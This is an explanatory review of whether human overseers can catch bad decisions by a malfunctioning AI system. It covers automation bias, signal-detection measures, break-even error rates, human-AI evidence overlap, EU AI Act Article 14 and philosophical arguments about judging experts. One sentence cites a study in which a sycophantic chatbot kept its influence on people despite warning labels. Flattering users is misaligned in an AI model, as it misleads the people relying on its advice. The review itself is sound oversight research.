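# Whether people can reliably detect bad decisions by a poorly functioning AI system

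## What detecting a bad decision involves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning a person, the overseer, to watch an AI system's decisions and to notice and correct the bad ones. AI systems read medical scans, rank job applicants and estimate which suspects will reoffend, and the organisations that use them often keep an overseer as a safeguard. Researchers had studied the same arrangement for decades in aviation and nuclear power before lawmakers took it up for AI.

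Suppose a clinic buys a program that checks digital stethoscope recordings for heart murmurs, extra sounds that can point to a faulty valve. The screen shows "present", "absent" or "unknown" for each patient. For eight months the answers are about as accurate as the manufacturer promised. Then the clinic moves to a noisier building, the recordings get worse, and the program begins to miss murmurs. The screen looks the same as before. The doctor still reads "absent" for most patients, and it is usually correct, since most patients have no murmur. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol, 2026) tested two such programs on a public collection of recordings in which about 74% of patients had no murmur. To catch the fault, the doctor would have to notice either that the program missed a particular patient's murmur, or that "absent" has come up too often since the move.

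### Four tasks that pass for one

"Catching errors" can refer to four different tasks. One is case-level detection, which means recognising that a single decision by the system is wrong, as when a doctor hears a murmur that the program has reported as "absent". Another is system-level detection, which means noticing that the system as a whole is less reliable than it was, or than its maker said it was. A person can do either of these without the other. Even a program that works properly misses some murmurs, so one missed murmur does not prove a fault. And a clinic manager could see that the share of "present" answers has halved since the move without being able to name any patient the program misjudged.

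The overseer then has to choose the right correction. Someone who rejects "absent" must still choose between "present" and "unknown". If the whole system is at fault, the overseer must decide whether to retrain it, restrict it to some patients or switch it off. The overseer also needs the authority and the time to act. A doctor who has four minutes per patient, or whose manager queries every decision to override the system, may let a wrong answer stand even after recognising it.

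These tasks often fall to different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for effective oversight, separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of how the AI performs over many tasks, and adds a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. In its worked example, a program looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong report, a clinical safety officer reviews emerging patterns, and a clinical lead can suspend the program. This division is sensible, but the radiologist may not see the overall figures and the safety officer may not see individual patients, so each depends on the other to pass on what they find.

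For monitoring to work, Gaube and colleagues require that the relevant information is available, that the overseer detects it and that the overseer interprets it correctly. For intervention to work, the overseer has to be able to act, and a workable action has to exist. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list from philosophy, law and psychology. Their overseer needs:

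- causal power, meaning an available action that makes a real difference;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see when to take that action;
- self-control, meaning the ability to decide and follow through, which a dull job can destroy if the mind cannot help wandering;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only when all four conditions are met. They add that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome.

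Researchers score overseers using several rates. The error rate is the share of all the system's decisions that are wrong. The hit rate is the share of those wrong decisions that the overseer flags as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of the system's right decisions that the overseer flags as wrong. A hit rate means little on its own, because someone who flags every decision has a perfect one. The correction rate is a more demanding measure, the share of cases the system gets wrong for which the overseer gives the right answer. The unaided baseline is how accurate people are on the same cases when they see no AI output. Researchers need this baseline to tell whether the system helped or hindered people.

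### How systems go wrong

Gaube and colleagues name several sources of harm, including drift, technical failure, attack and unfair treatment. An overseer can see some of these in a single case, but others only in the combined results of many cases.

| Malfunction | In the murmur clinic | Trace in a single case | Trace across many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift: the cases gradually stop resembling the training data | Older patients move into the area | An error, but one that looks ordinary | Yes, if someone later learns the true diagnoses |
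| Faulty inputs | The stethoscope loses contact with the chest | Often in the recording, seldom in the answer | Yes, if the fault is frequent |
| Misconfiguration | An update resets the threshold for "present" | Seldom, unless the setting is wildly off | Yes, often as a sudden jump in the share of one answer |
| Attack | Someone alters a recording to hide a murmur | Yes, if the doctor examines the patient | Hardly any, if the attacker picks few targets |
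| Bias built in from the start | The program learned from very few infants | An error, but one that looks ordinary | Only if someone compares groups of patients |

A doctor who sees one patient at a time can still correct an error caused by drift or built-in bias, but cannot easily tell it from the occasional mistake of a sound program. Built-in bias poses a further difficulty because it does not change over time, so comparing this month with last month does not reveal it.

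When inputs are faulty, detecting a bad decision depends largely on whether the overseer looks at the input at all. Ladislaus and colleagues list background noise, patient movement and lost stethoscope contact among the things that spoil heart recordings. They tested their two programs on recordings with added artificial noise. Under the harshest click-like noise, one program's accuracy fell to 0.23, while the other's was still 0.68. Artificial noise may not behave like noise in a real clinic, but the result means a doctor cannot infer from one program how the same fault will affect another.

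A bad input can also produce an answer that looks normal. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* covers two programs that use ultrasound images to estimate what share of its blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. When the images were noisy or atypical, the estimates tended towards 50% to 70%, which looks normal, regardless of the patient's true value. A doctor who reads only the number may therefore wrongly conclude that the patient's heart is healthy.

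Checking results across many cases helps only if the right measure is used. Ladislaus and colleagues retrained a program on noisy recordings, then tested it on recordings with mild clicks, a kind of noise absent from its training. The share of patients without a murmur whom it correctly cleared fell from 76.5% to 63%, and plain accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points. The official score for the task fell by only 0.74 points because it gives a patient with a murmur five times the weight of a patient without one, so a clinic that tracked only this score would have seen almost no change.

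### Automation bias and complacency

People may not look at the evidence of a fault even when it is plain. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the system did not flag. The same mistake can be either kind, depending on what the program displays. If it displays "absent" and a doctor sends home a patient with an audible murmur, the doctor has made an error of commission. If it displays a result only when it suspects a murmur, the same miss is an error of omission.

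*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a way, proposed by Goddard and colleagues in 2012, to measure the bias by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed their answer to match a wrong output. This separates bias from inability, since the person had already got the case right. It works only where people record a judgement before they see the output. Making them do so is called cognitive forcing, which researchers have also tried as a remedy. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave 48 physicians a steadily worsening heart-sound program, and cognitive forcing did not prevent a decline among them.

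Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has so far worked well. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system performs reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows for a while, as in the eight good months at the clinic, checking less can become a habit, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

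According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The bias can also take the form of self-doubt. Wevolver's *AI enabled stethoscope can miss the beat in pets* quotes the veterinary cardiologist Kursten Pierce on vets using stethoscopes whose diagnostic AI was trained on human hearts. The vets had good reason to distrust it on dogs and cats, but Pierce's team heard from vets "who were second-guessing themselves". Nobody counted how many reacted this way.

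### Two standards of success

By one standard, oversight succeeds if the person and the system together perform better than the system alone, since the overseer is then worth having. By another, it succeeds if they perform no worse than the person alone, since the system has then at least done no damage.

Suppose the doctor alone diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, the program alone 90, and the two together 85. The pair does better than the doctor but worse than the program, so on accuracy the clinic should have let the program decide. Now suppose the program deteriorates to 60 and the pair to 70. A manager could truthfully report that oversight is working, because the pair diagnoses ten more patients correctly than the program alone. But the doctor would have diagnosed ten more than the pair without seeing the program's answers.

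*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that the team, the unaided person, or the AI alone can be the most accurate, depending on how capable the AI is, how much its evidence overlaps with the person's, and how the person combines the two. A doctor and a program that pick up the same cues, for example, will tend to miss the same murmurs. In the paper's data, AI assistance raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, although they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that its evidence deserved. A large gain can therefore still leave much of the system's value unused. But a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that on average teams did less well than the better of the two working alone.

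Gaube and colleagues rank synergy, meaning a team that outperforms both of its members, as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Error detection is less demanding, and handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches its limits, is less demanding still. The researchers judge all three by how much harm each prevents. By that measure, an overseer who slightly lowers overall accuracy but stops the errors that kill people could still count as effective, even though neither accuracy standard would reflect that benefit.

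### What the law assumes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be in a position to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, with a view to detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
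- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system, with a button or something similar.

Article 14 covers both system-level detection, which monitoring for dysfunctions involves, and case-level detection, which a well-judged override requires. It obliges providers to enable people to do these things, but it doesn't specify what share of bad decisions they must catch, and it adopts neither standard of success. A person can also be fully aware of automation bias and still give in to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses Article 14 as its key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately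 verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

Article 14 is not yet binding, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to "stand-alone" systems, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls them, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. A murmur detector sold as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

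The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has warned against resting rules on a simple picture of oversight. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published in September of that year, sets out twelve flawed assumptions. Two are about the technology: that systems will meet only the conditions their designers foresaw, and that they will hand over control when a case is unusual. Three are about the operators, who supposedly know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. The remaining seven are about the two in combination:

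- automation does not influence human judgement;
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises it;
- operators have the authority to decide;
- operators have adequate means to override;
- transparency and explanations improve oversight;
- people and machines work better together;
- oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.

The EDPS gives a case for each assumption. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres were formally allowed to override a program that sorted jobseekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to claim back benefits, many employees processed debt notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. These cases show that each assumption can fail, but the EDPS chose them as illustrations,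 so they don't show how often this happens.

In *Better together?*, the legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) accept that overseers may rely too much on the system, or have too little time or knowledge to challenge it. They still find oversight preferable from a regulator's point of view. Besides reducing errors and bias, they see it as a way to make a human answerable for the decision and to bring empathy to someone's circumstances. Empathy may be worth having even from an overseer who is poor at spotting errors. Holding such an overseer accountable is harder to justify. If Sterz and colleagues are right that people are responsible only where they had enough knowledge and control, an overseer who could not have told the wrong decision from a right one is hard to blame.

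## The probabilities that decide whether a check helps

We can measure how well an overseer tells wrong decisions from right ones. Whether adding that person reduces or increases errors depends on their hit rate (the share of wrong decisions they catch), their false alarm rate (the share of right decisions they flag as wrong) and the system's own error rate. An overseer who reduces errors in a poor system can therefore increase them in a good one.

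### Sensitivity and suspicion

Signal detection theory describes mathematically how people distinguish a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight by treating an error in the system's output as the signal. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness to identify the unfair ones.

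The theory assumes that every decision looks suspect to the overseer to some degree. Wrong decisions look more suspect on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer flags every decision that looks more suspect than some threshold. Sensitivity is how much more suspect wrong decisions look than right ones. Response bias is the overseer's readiness to flag, which depends on the threshold. In the standard version, described in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the levels of suspicion for right and wrong decisions form two bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the overseer cannot tell wrong decisions from right ones.

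Both quantities follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, and c is the position of the line. A lower c means a more suspicious overseer. An overseer with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and a c of 0.22.

Suppose a manager tells this overseer to be more suspicious. The instruction contains no information about any particular case, so it can move the line but not the two curves. If the hit rate rises to 90%, the false alarm rate must rise to 20%, because d′ stays at 2.12. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that audit recommendations, points out that a single accuracy score cannot show whether a judge has become better at seeing errors or only more suspicious.

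An instruction could raise sensitivity if it led people to gather more evidence, such as by listening to each heart for longer. That takes time and attention, which are hard to sustain when errors are rare. A warning may also fail to reduce a system's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot, but none made people less susceptible to its advice.

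AI output can unintentionally change people's threshold, meaning how much evidence they need before they report that something is present. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d′), but people who saw recommendations had a lower threshold for reporting a theme. People who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. Another design gave people tools to explore the evidence without a recommendation, and their threshold stayed close to that of people working alone. Because participants were looking for themes, the experiment shows how recommendations shift judgements about a case, but only indirectly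 how people detect the system's errors.

Useful information can also improve sensitivity. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients unaided and then again with a card showing an AI's provisional category. They recognised 53.9% of precancerous or malignant lesions unaided and 75.0% with the card, while false alarms rose only from 9.4% to 11.9%. Based on those rates, d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.9, and the clinicians' threshold for calling a lesion precancerous or malignant fell from 0.61 to 0.25. The gain in recognised lesions is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 4 to 42 percentage points), and some of it may come from assessing the same patients a second time.

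### The break-even point

Suppose an overseer with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and every flag reverses the decision. Because there are only two possible answers, each hit corrects an error and each false alarm creates one.

| Per 1,000 decisions | 2% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 20 | 400 |
| Errors the overseer corrects | 16 | 320 |
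| Errors the overseer misses | 4 | 80 |
| Right decisions the overseer spoils | 98 | 60 |
| Errors after the check | 102 | 140 |

The overseer is equally skilled in both columns. With the better system, the check raises the number of errors from 20 to 102. The overseer corrects 80% of the 20 wrong decisions, which leaves 4 errors, but also overturns 10% of the 980 right ones, which adds 98. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies.

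The condition for a useful check follows directly. If e is the error rate, the overseer corrects a share e × H of all decisions and spoils a share (1 − e) × F. The check reduces errors only if it corrects more than it spoils:

e / (1 − e) > F / H

In the example, F / H is 0.125, so the check helps only if the system's error rate exceeds 0.125 / 1.125, or about 11%. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, an overseer who catches 80% of errors would need a false alarm rate below about 1.6% to help.

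If the overseer is more suspicious, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the errors left after the check rise from 102 to 198 with the good system and from 140 to 160 with the bad one. Flagging less readily would help with the good system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people use AI, gives the standard formula for the best threshold for flagging. When all mistakes matter equally, the overseer should flag a decision only if the evidence is more than (1 − e) / e times as likely under an error as under a right decision, where e is the system's error rate. For a 2% error rate that ratio is 49. An overseer with a d′ of 2.12 who used this threshold would flag about 22% of the wrong decisions and 0.2% of the right ones, so errors would fall only from 20 without a check to between 17 and 18. For a 40% error rate the ratio is 1.5,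 which is close to the threshold the overseer in the example already uses. The overseer therefore needs to know the system's error rate to know how suspicious to be.

Mistakes are seldom equally harmful, and the formula can account for this. Suppose a doctor reviews only the cases where a program reports no heart murmur, and that missing a murmur does ten times as much harm as sending a healthy patient for an unnecessary scan. The break-even error rate then drops from 11% to about 1.2%. With a 2% error rate, the check in the table still raises the number of errors from 20 to 102, but it reduces total harm from 200 units to 138, so it is worth keeping if judged by harm rather than accuracy.

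Reviewing also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a person should check a field that software has read from a document. Review pays only if

q < 1 − r − k / L

where q is the chance that the field is already correct, r is the chance that it is wrong after review, k is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. (The original writes k as c.) Applied to the table, r is 14% for the bad system, so a review is worth at most 26% of what an error costs. For the good system r is 10.2%, and even a free review would lose money.

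In yes-or-no decisions, catching an error also corrects it. Where there are three or more possible answers, as in the murmur clinic, an overseer can catch an error and still choose another wrong answer, so the break-even condition must use the correction rate instead of the hit rate. If the overseer in the example found the right answer for only three quarters of the errors caught, the correction rate would be 60% and the break-even error rate would rise from 11% to 14%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for the US food benefits programme, models the two steps separately. Its AI flags 80% of detectable errors and its reviewers correct 80% of the errors flagged, so reviewing only the flagged cases removes 64% of detectable errors. Failed corrections still take up reviewers' time.

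An organisation can apply any of these conditions only if it has measured its overseers' rates. One way to do that is to plant known errors among real cases, but a small number of planted errors gives unreliable figures. For example, an overseer who catches five out of five has an infinite d′ by the formula. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a common correction, which adds half a hit and one planted error to the counts, so that five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that regulators' tests will fall somewhere between checklists and experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that an overseer has an override button, but not what the overseer's false alarm rate is.

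### Who is right when they disagree

Most overseers cannot directly see the system's errors, so they form their own opinion of the case and treat a disagreement with the system as evidence that something is wrong. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and examines how often the doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

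This calculation assumes that the question has two possible answers and that the doctor's and the system's errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the system gets wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% of cases, and the doctor is right and the system wrong in 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 18 / 26, or 69%, of those. The table repeats the calculation for a better and a worse system, with the same doctor.

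| System's accuracy | Share of cases with a disagreement | System right when they disagree | Accuracy if the system always prevails | Accuracy if the doctor always prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 95% | 80% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% | 60% | 80% |

A doctor who overrides the 95% system at every disagreement is wrong about five times out of six. Doing the same with the 60% system is right almost three times out of four. A disagreement can look the same to the doctor with either system, so the doctor needs to know which system is in use to choose the right policy. The break-even condition gives the same answer. A doctor who flags every disagreement has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so the check helps only when the system is wrong in more than 20% of cases, which is the doctor's own error rate.

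Doctors are surer of some opinions than of others, so they need not treat all disagreements with the system alike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the best strategy for a person who sees a system's yes-or-no output. The person should require less evidence to accept a "yes" when the system's output is also "yes", and more when it is "no". If the system is right 95% of the time, that means overriding it only when one's own evidence favours the other answer by more than 19 to 1. If the doctor's evidence follows the bell curves described above, and half of cases have murmurs, this strategy corrects about 18% of the system's errors and overturns about 0.5% of its right answers. Errors fall from 50 per 1,000 to about 45. So a doctor who is wrong four times as often as the system can still improve on its results slightly, if the doctor knows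 how accurate the system is and almost always accepts its answer.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people underestimate accurate systems even when they have seen the statistics, and that the person responsible for a decision feels a need to contribute to it. Both tendencies would lead people to override these systems too often.

### What the disagreement rate reveals

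A doctor's rate of disagreement with the system is much better evidence of the system's accuracy than any one disagreement. If the doctor is 80% accurate and the two make errors independently, they disagree in a share of cases equal to 0.8 − 0.6 × the system's accuracy. When the system's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, disagreements rise from 23% to 44% of cases. A clinic can also use this formula to estimate the system's accuracy from the disagreement rate, without knowing the true diagnoses.

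The number of cases needed depends on how far the system's accuracy falls. Suppose the clinic wants a test that wrongly reports a fall only 5% of the time and detects a real one 80% of the time. By the usual normal approximation, detecting a fall from 95% to 60% takes about 28 cases (an exact calculation gives a few more), or less than two days at 20 patients a day. A fall from 95% to 90% raises disagreements only from 23% to 26%, so detecting it takes about 1,250 cases, or three months of working days. If the clinic learned the true diagnoses, it could count the system's errors directly and would need only about 150 cases.

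These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The doctor records a judgement before seeing the system's answer, as under cognitive forcing.
- The clinic already knows that 23% is the normal rate.
- The doctor's accuracy stays at 80%.
- The doctor and the system are each as accurate on patients with a murmur as on those without, and their errors are independent.

The calculation depends heavily on the overseer's skill. If the doctor were right in only 60% of cases, a drop in the program's accuracy from 95% to 60% would raise disagreements from 41% to 48%, and detecting it would take about 310 cases instead of 28. A change in the doctor can also look like a change in the system. If the building gets noisier and the doctor's accuracy falls to 70%, disagreements rise to 32% even though the program's accuracy stays at 95%.

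The least plausible assumption is that the doctor and the system err independently. A faint murmur is hard for both to detect, and noise on a recording can mislead both. Even without independence, in yes-or-no decisions the more accurate of the two is still right in most disagreements, because the share of cases where only the system is right minus the share where only the doctor is right equals the system's accuracy minus the doctor's. But the disagreement rate becomes a less reliable warning. In the extreme case where the doctor errs only on cases the system also gets wrong, a doctor who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 60% of the time disagree in just 20% of cases. A clinic used to a rate of 23% would see a slight drop, which would look like an improvement even though its system was failing.

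### Shared evidence and double counting

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues replace the assumption of independence with an explicit model of shared evidence. A worker answers a yes-or-no question after seeing an AI's assessment, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct beforehand. The evidence consists of separate cues, such as the pitch and the timing of a heart sound. The worker and the AI each have some of the cues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker also has.

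Each side's cues add up to a score for or against "yes". A side's capability, written P for the person and S for the system, is higher when its cues are more informative. Someone who relies only on the person's score is right with probability Φ(√(P/2)), and someone who relies only on the system's score is right with probability Φ(√(S/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a capability of about 1.4, and 95% to about 5.4.

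The worker multiplies her own score by a weight u and the AI's by a weight v, adds the two and goes with the sign of the total. Her accuracy is then Φ(r), with

r = (uP + vS) / √(2(u²P + v²S + 2uvSλ))

The numerator is how strongly the evidence favours the right answer on average, and the denominator is how much the total varies from case to case. The last term, 2uvSλ, accounts for the variation that overlap adds, since a misleading cue that both the worker and the AI rely on enters the total twice.

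A worker who chose the ideal weights would be at least as accurate as either she or the AI alone, and more accurate unless the AI already had all her cues. Even a worker who is less accurate than the AI can therefore help if she has evidence that it lacks. If their evidence did not overlap, a worker who is 80% accurate and an AI that is 95% accurate could reach about 97% together. This is higher than the two-threshold strategy achieves, because here the worker sees how strong the AI's evidence is as well as which answer it supports.

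Kong and colleagues allow for two departures from the ideal. One is correlation neglect: the worker treats the AI's evidence as if it were all new, and so counts the shared part twice. The other is miscalibrated trust, a number t by which she multiplies the weight that the AI's evidence deserves, so that 1 is full trust and 0.5 is half. A worker who neglects the overlap completely has weights u = 1 and v = t, and the possible pairings then fall into three regions:

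- Impairment, where the person alone is most accurate. This occurs only if λ exceeds 1 − t/2, and then whenever S is below P(t + 2λ − 2)/t.
- Automation, where the AI alone is most accurate. With some overlap, this occurs whenever S is above P(2t − 1 + √((2t − 1)² + 8tλ))/(4tλ).
- Complementarity, where the pair is most accurate, which covers the ground between the two.

As overlap grows, the region of complementarity shrinks from both sides. At complete overlap, only the point where the worker and the AI are equally capable remains.

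In the impairment region, a more accurate AI can make the pair less accurate. Suppose a worker who is right 80% of the time fully trusts an AI that shares 90% of its cues with her. If the AI is no better than a coin toss, its score has no weight in the model and she stays at 80%. As the AI's accuracy rises to 67%, hers falls to 79%, because the AI mostly repeats evidence she has already used. The pair does better than she would alone only once the AI's accuracy passes about 77%. The loss here is one percentage point, but it grows with trust. If she gave the AI's evidence double weight, her lowest accuracy would be about 77%.

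Too little trust can make the pair less accurate than the AI alone. If the 80% worker gives a 95% AI with no overlap only a quarter of the weight it deserves, the pair reaches about 93%. Lower trust therefore reduces the harm from a weak and redundant AI, but also reduces the benefit of a strong one. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust is not always the right target. They also prove that when one answer is more common than the other, as "absent" is in the murmur clinic, the regions of impairment and automation are at least as large as the formulas imply.

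### What the ChatBench data add

Kong and colleagues estimated the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which paid online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a reply from one of two AI models and answered again. The analysis uses 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all from cases where the AI gave a definite answer. Workers' accuracy rose 21 points, from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with help.

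With GPT-4o, the stronger model, the pair scored 85.1% and the AI alone 88.4%, so this pairing falls in the automation region. With Llama-3.1-8b, the pair scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, too close to tell apart. Workers treated the two AIs almost the same, so the results differ mainly because GPT-4o is more capable. The counts that Kong and colleagues report imply that workers ended up with the right answer on about 38% of the questions GPT-4o got wrong, and with a wrong answer on about 9% of those it got right. For Llama the figures are about 33% and 8%. Both pairs of rates give a break-even error rate of roughly 19%. GPT-4o was wrong on 12% of the questions, well below that rate, so the workers' changes lowered accuracy. Llama was wrong on 21%, slightly above it, so their changes left accuracy about level.

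We can't tell whether a correction rate of 38% reflects an ability to catch errors without knowing how accurate the workers were unaided. Some of them had the right answer before they saw the AI's and kept it. A worker who ignored the AI altogether would have a correction rate equal to her unaided accuracy on the same questions.

The estimate of trust is fairly firm. Workers gave the AI's evidence 0.285 of the weight it deserved (95% interval 0.25 to 0.32), and other reasonable ways of preparing the data put the figure between 0.22 and 0.37. The evidence on double counting is much weaker. Two methods gave very different values for how far workers allowed for overlap, and different answers about which AI overlapped more with the workers. The preferred method puts the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and at 20% in mathematics but about zero in moral reasoning. At the level of trust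 these workers showed, impairment would require an overlap above 86%. ChatBench therefore supports the part of the model about undertrust, but the prediction that a better AI can make people worse remains theoretical. The questions also had four options where the model assumes two, and online workers answering trivia-like questions are very different from clinicians making decisions about patients.

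Kong and colleagues also simulated a worker with better-calibrated trust, who used her stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on each question to choose between her own answer and the AI's. With GPT-4o, the simulated worker sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the weaker AI, the simulated worker did 1.4 points worse than the real ones, probably because the real workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. In that case, reading the answer seems to have helped more than knowing how often such answers are right.

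## Philosophical arguments about judging a more reliable system

A doctor who is right in 80% of cases will usually be wrong when disagreeing with a program that is right in 95%. Philosophers have long asked the more general question of whether people can judge someone who knows more than they do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it back to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Applied to AI, the doubt becomes a short argument:

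1. To detect a source's errors reliably, a person must be a better judge of the matter than the source.
2. Organisations adopt AI systems where the systems are the better judges.
3. So the people who oversee these systems cannot reliably detect their errors.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. But both have exceptions, and the exceptions show where an overseer can be useful.

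### Detecting errors without being the better judge

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Few people know how to repair a faulty air-conditioning system, but as Goldman points out, anyone can see whether it works afterwards. How much this helps an overseer depends on the output. If a program marks the moment in a recording where it found a heart murmur, the doctor can replay that second and listen. Missed murmurs are harder to detect than false alarms, because to check a report of no murmur, the doctor has to listen to the whole recording, which is the task the program has just performed.

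A person may also have evidence that the system lacks. Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener has reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. They now know the descriptions are worthless, even though they still know nothing about the cars. Similarly, a nurse who sees that the stethoscope has slipped off the patient's chest can reject the program's answer without any skill at hearing murmurs.

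Some questions also become easier to answer with time. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" for people who cannot assess it and "exoteric" for people who can, and the same statement can be esoteric in one year and exoteric in another. So people who could never have made a system's predictions can still compare them with what happened. This comparison helps with system-level detection, but it comes too late for the patient concerned. Some decisions also make it impossible. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant on a program's advice never learns how well that applicant would have done the job.

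The first premise is nearly true when the system gives only a yes-or-no answer, the overseer has the same evidence and nobody yet knows the outcome. Even with the best strategy, the doctor who is right 80% of the time catches only about 18% of the errors of a program that is right 95% of the time.

The claim that the system is the better judge usually refers to its average performance in tests. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that research often inflates such claims. A true claim can also become false. If the program's accuracy drops from 95% to 60%, the doctor becomes the better judge, and the sceptical argument no longer applies. But the screen looks the same, so a doctor who had good reason to accept the argument last month seems to have equally good reason today. The doctor's opinion on single cases is most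 useful after the system has failed, but knowing that it has failed requires system-level detection.

### What a novice can learn about an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees. He considers a novice who has no opinions on a subject, or too little confidence in them to use them, and who must choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice lacks the experts' reasons but may still have grounds for thinking one expert has better reasons than the other. Goldman lists five sources of evidence for this judgment, and each has at least a partial counterpart for AI.

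| Evidence about a human expert | Counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Arguments for the expert's own view and against the rival's | Explanations, if the system produces any |
| Agreement from other experts | Agreement from other systems or from doctors |
| Appraisals by third parties, including credentials | Certification and independent tests |
| Interests and biases | The maker's interest in selling the product, and biases in the training data |
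| Track record | Results on past cases, often more cases than one person could ever judge |

Some overseers resemble this novice more than others do. A clerk who processes a fraud program's alerts may have only the novice's ways of assessing it. A cardiologist who oversees a medical program can also compare its answers with their own, a method that Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration.

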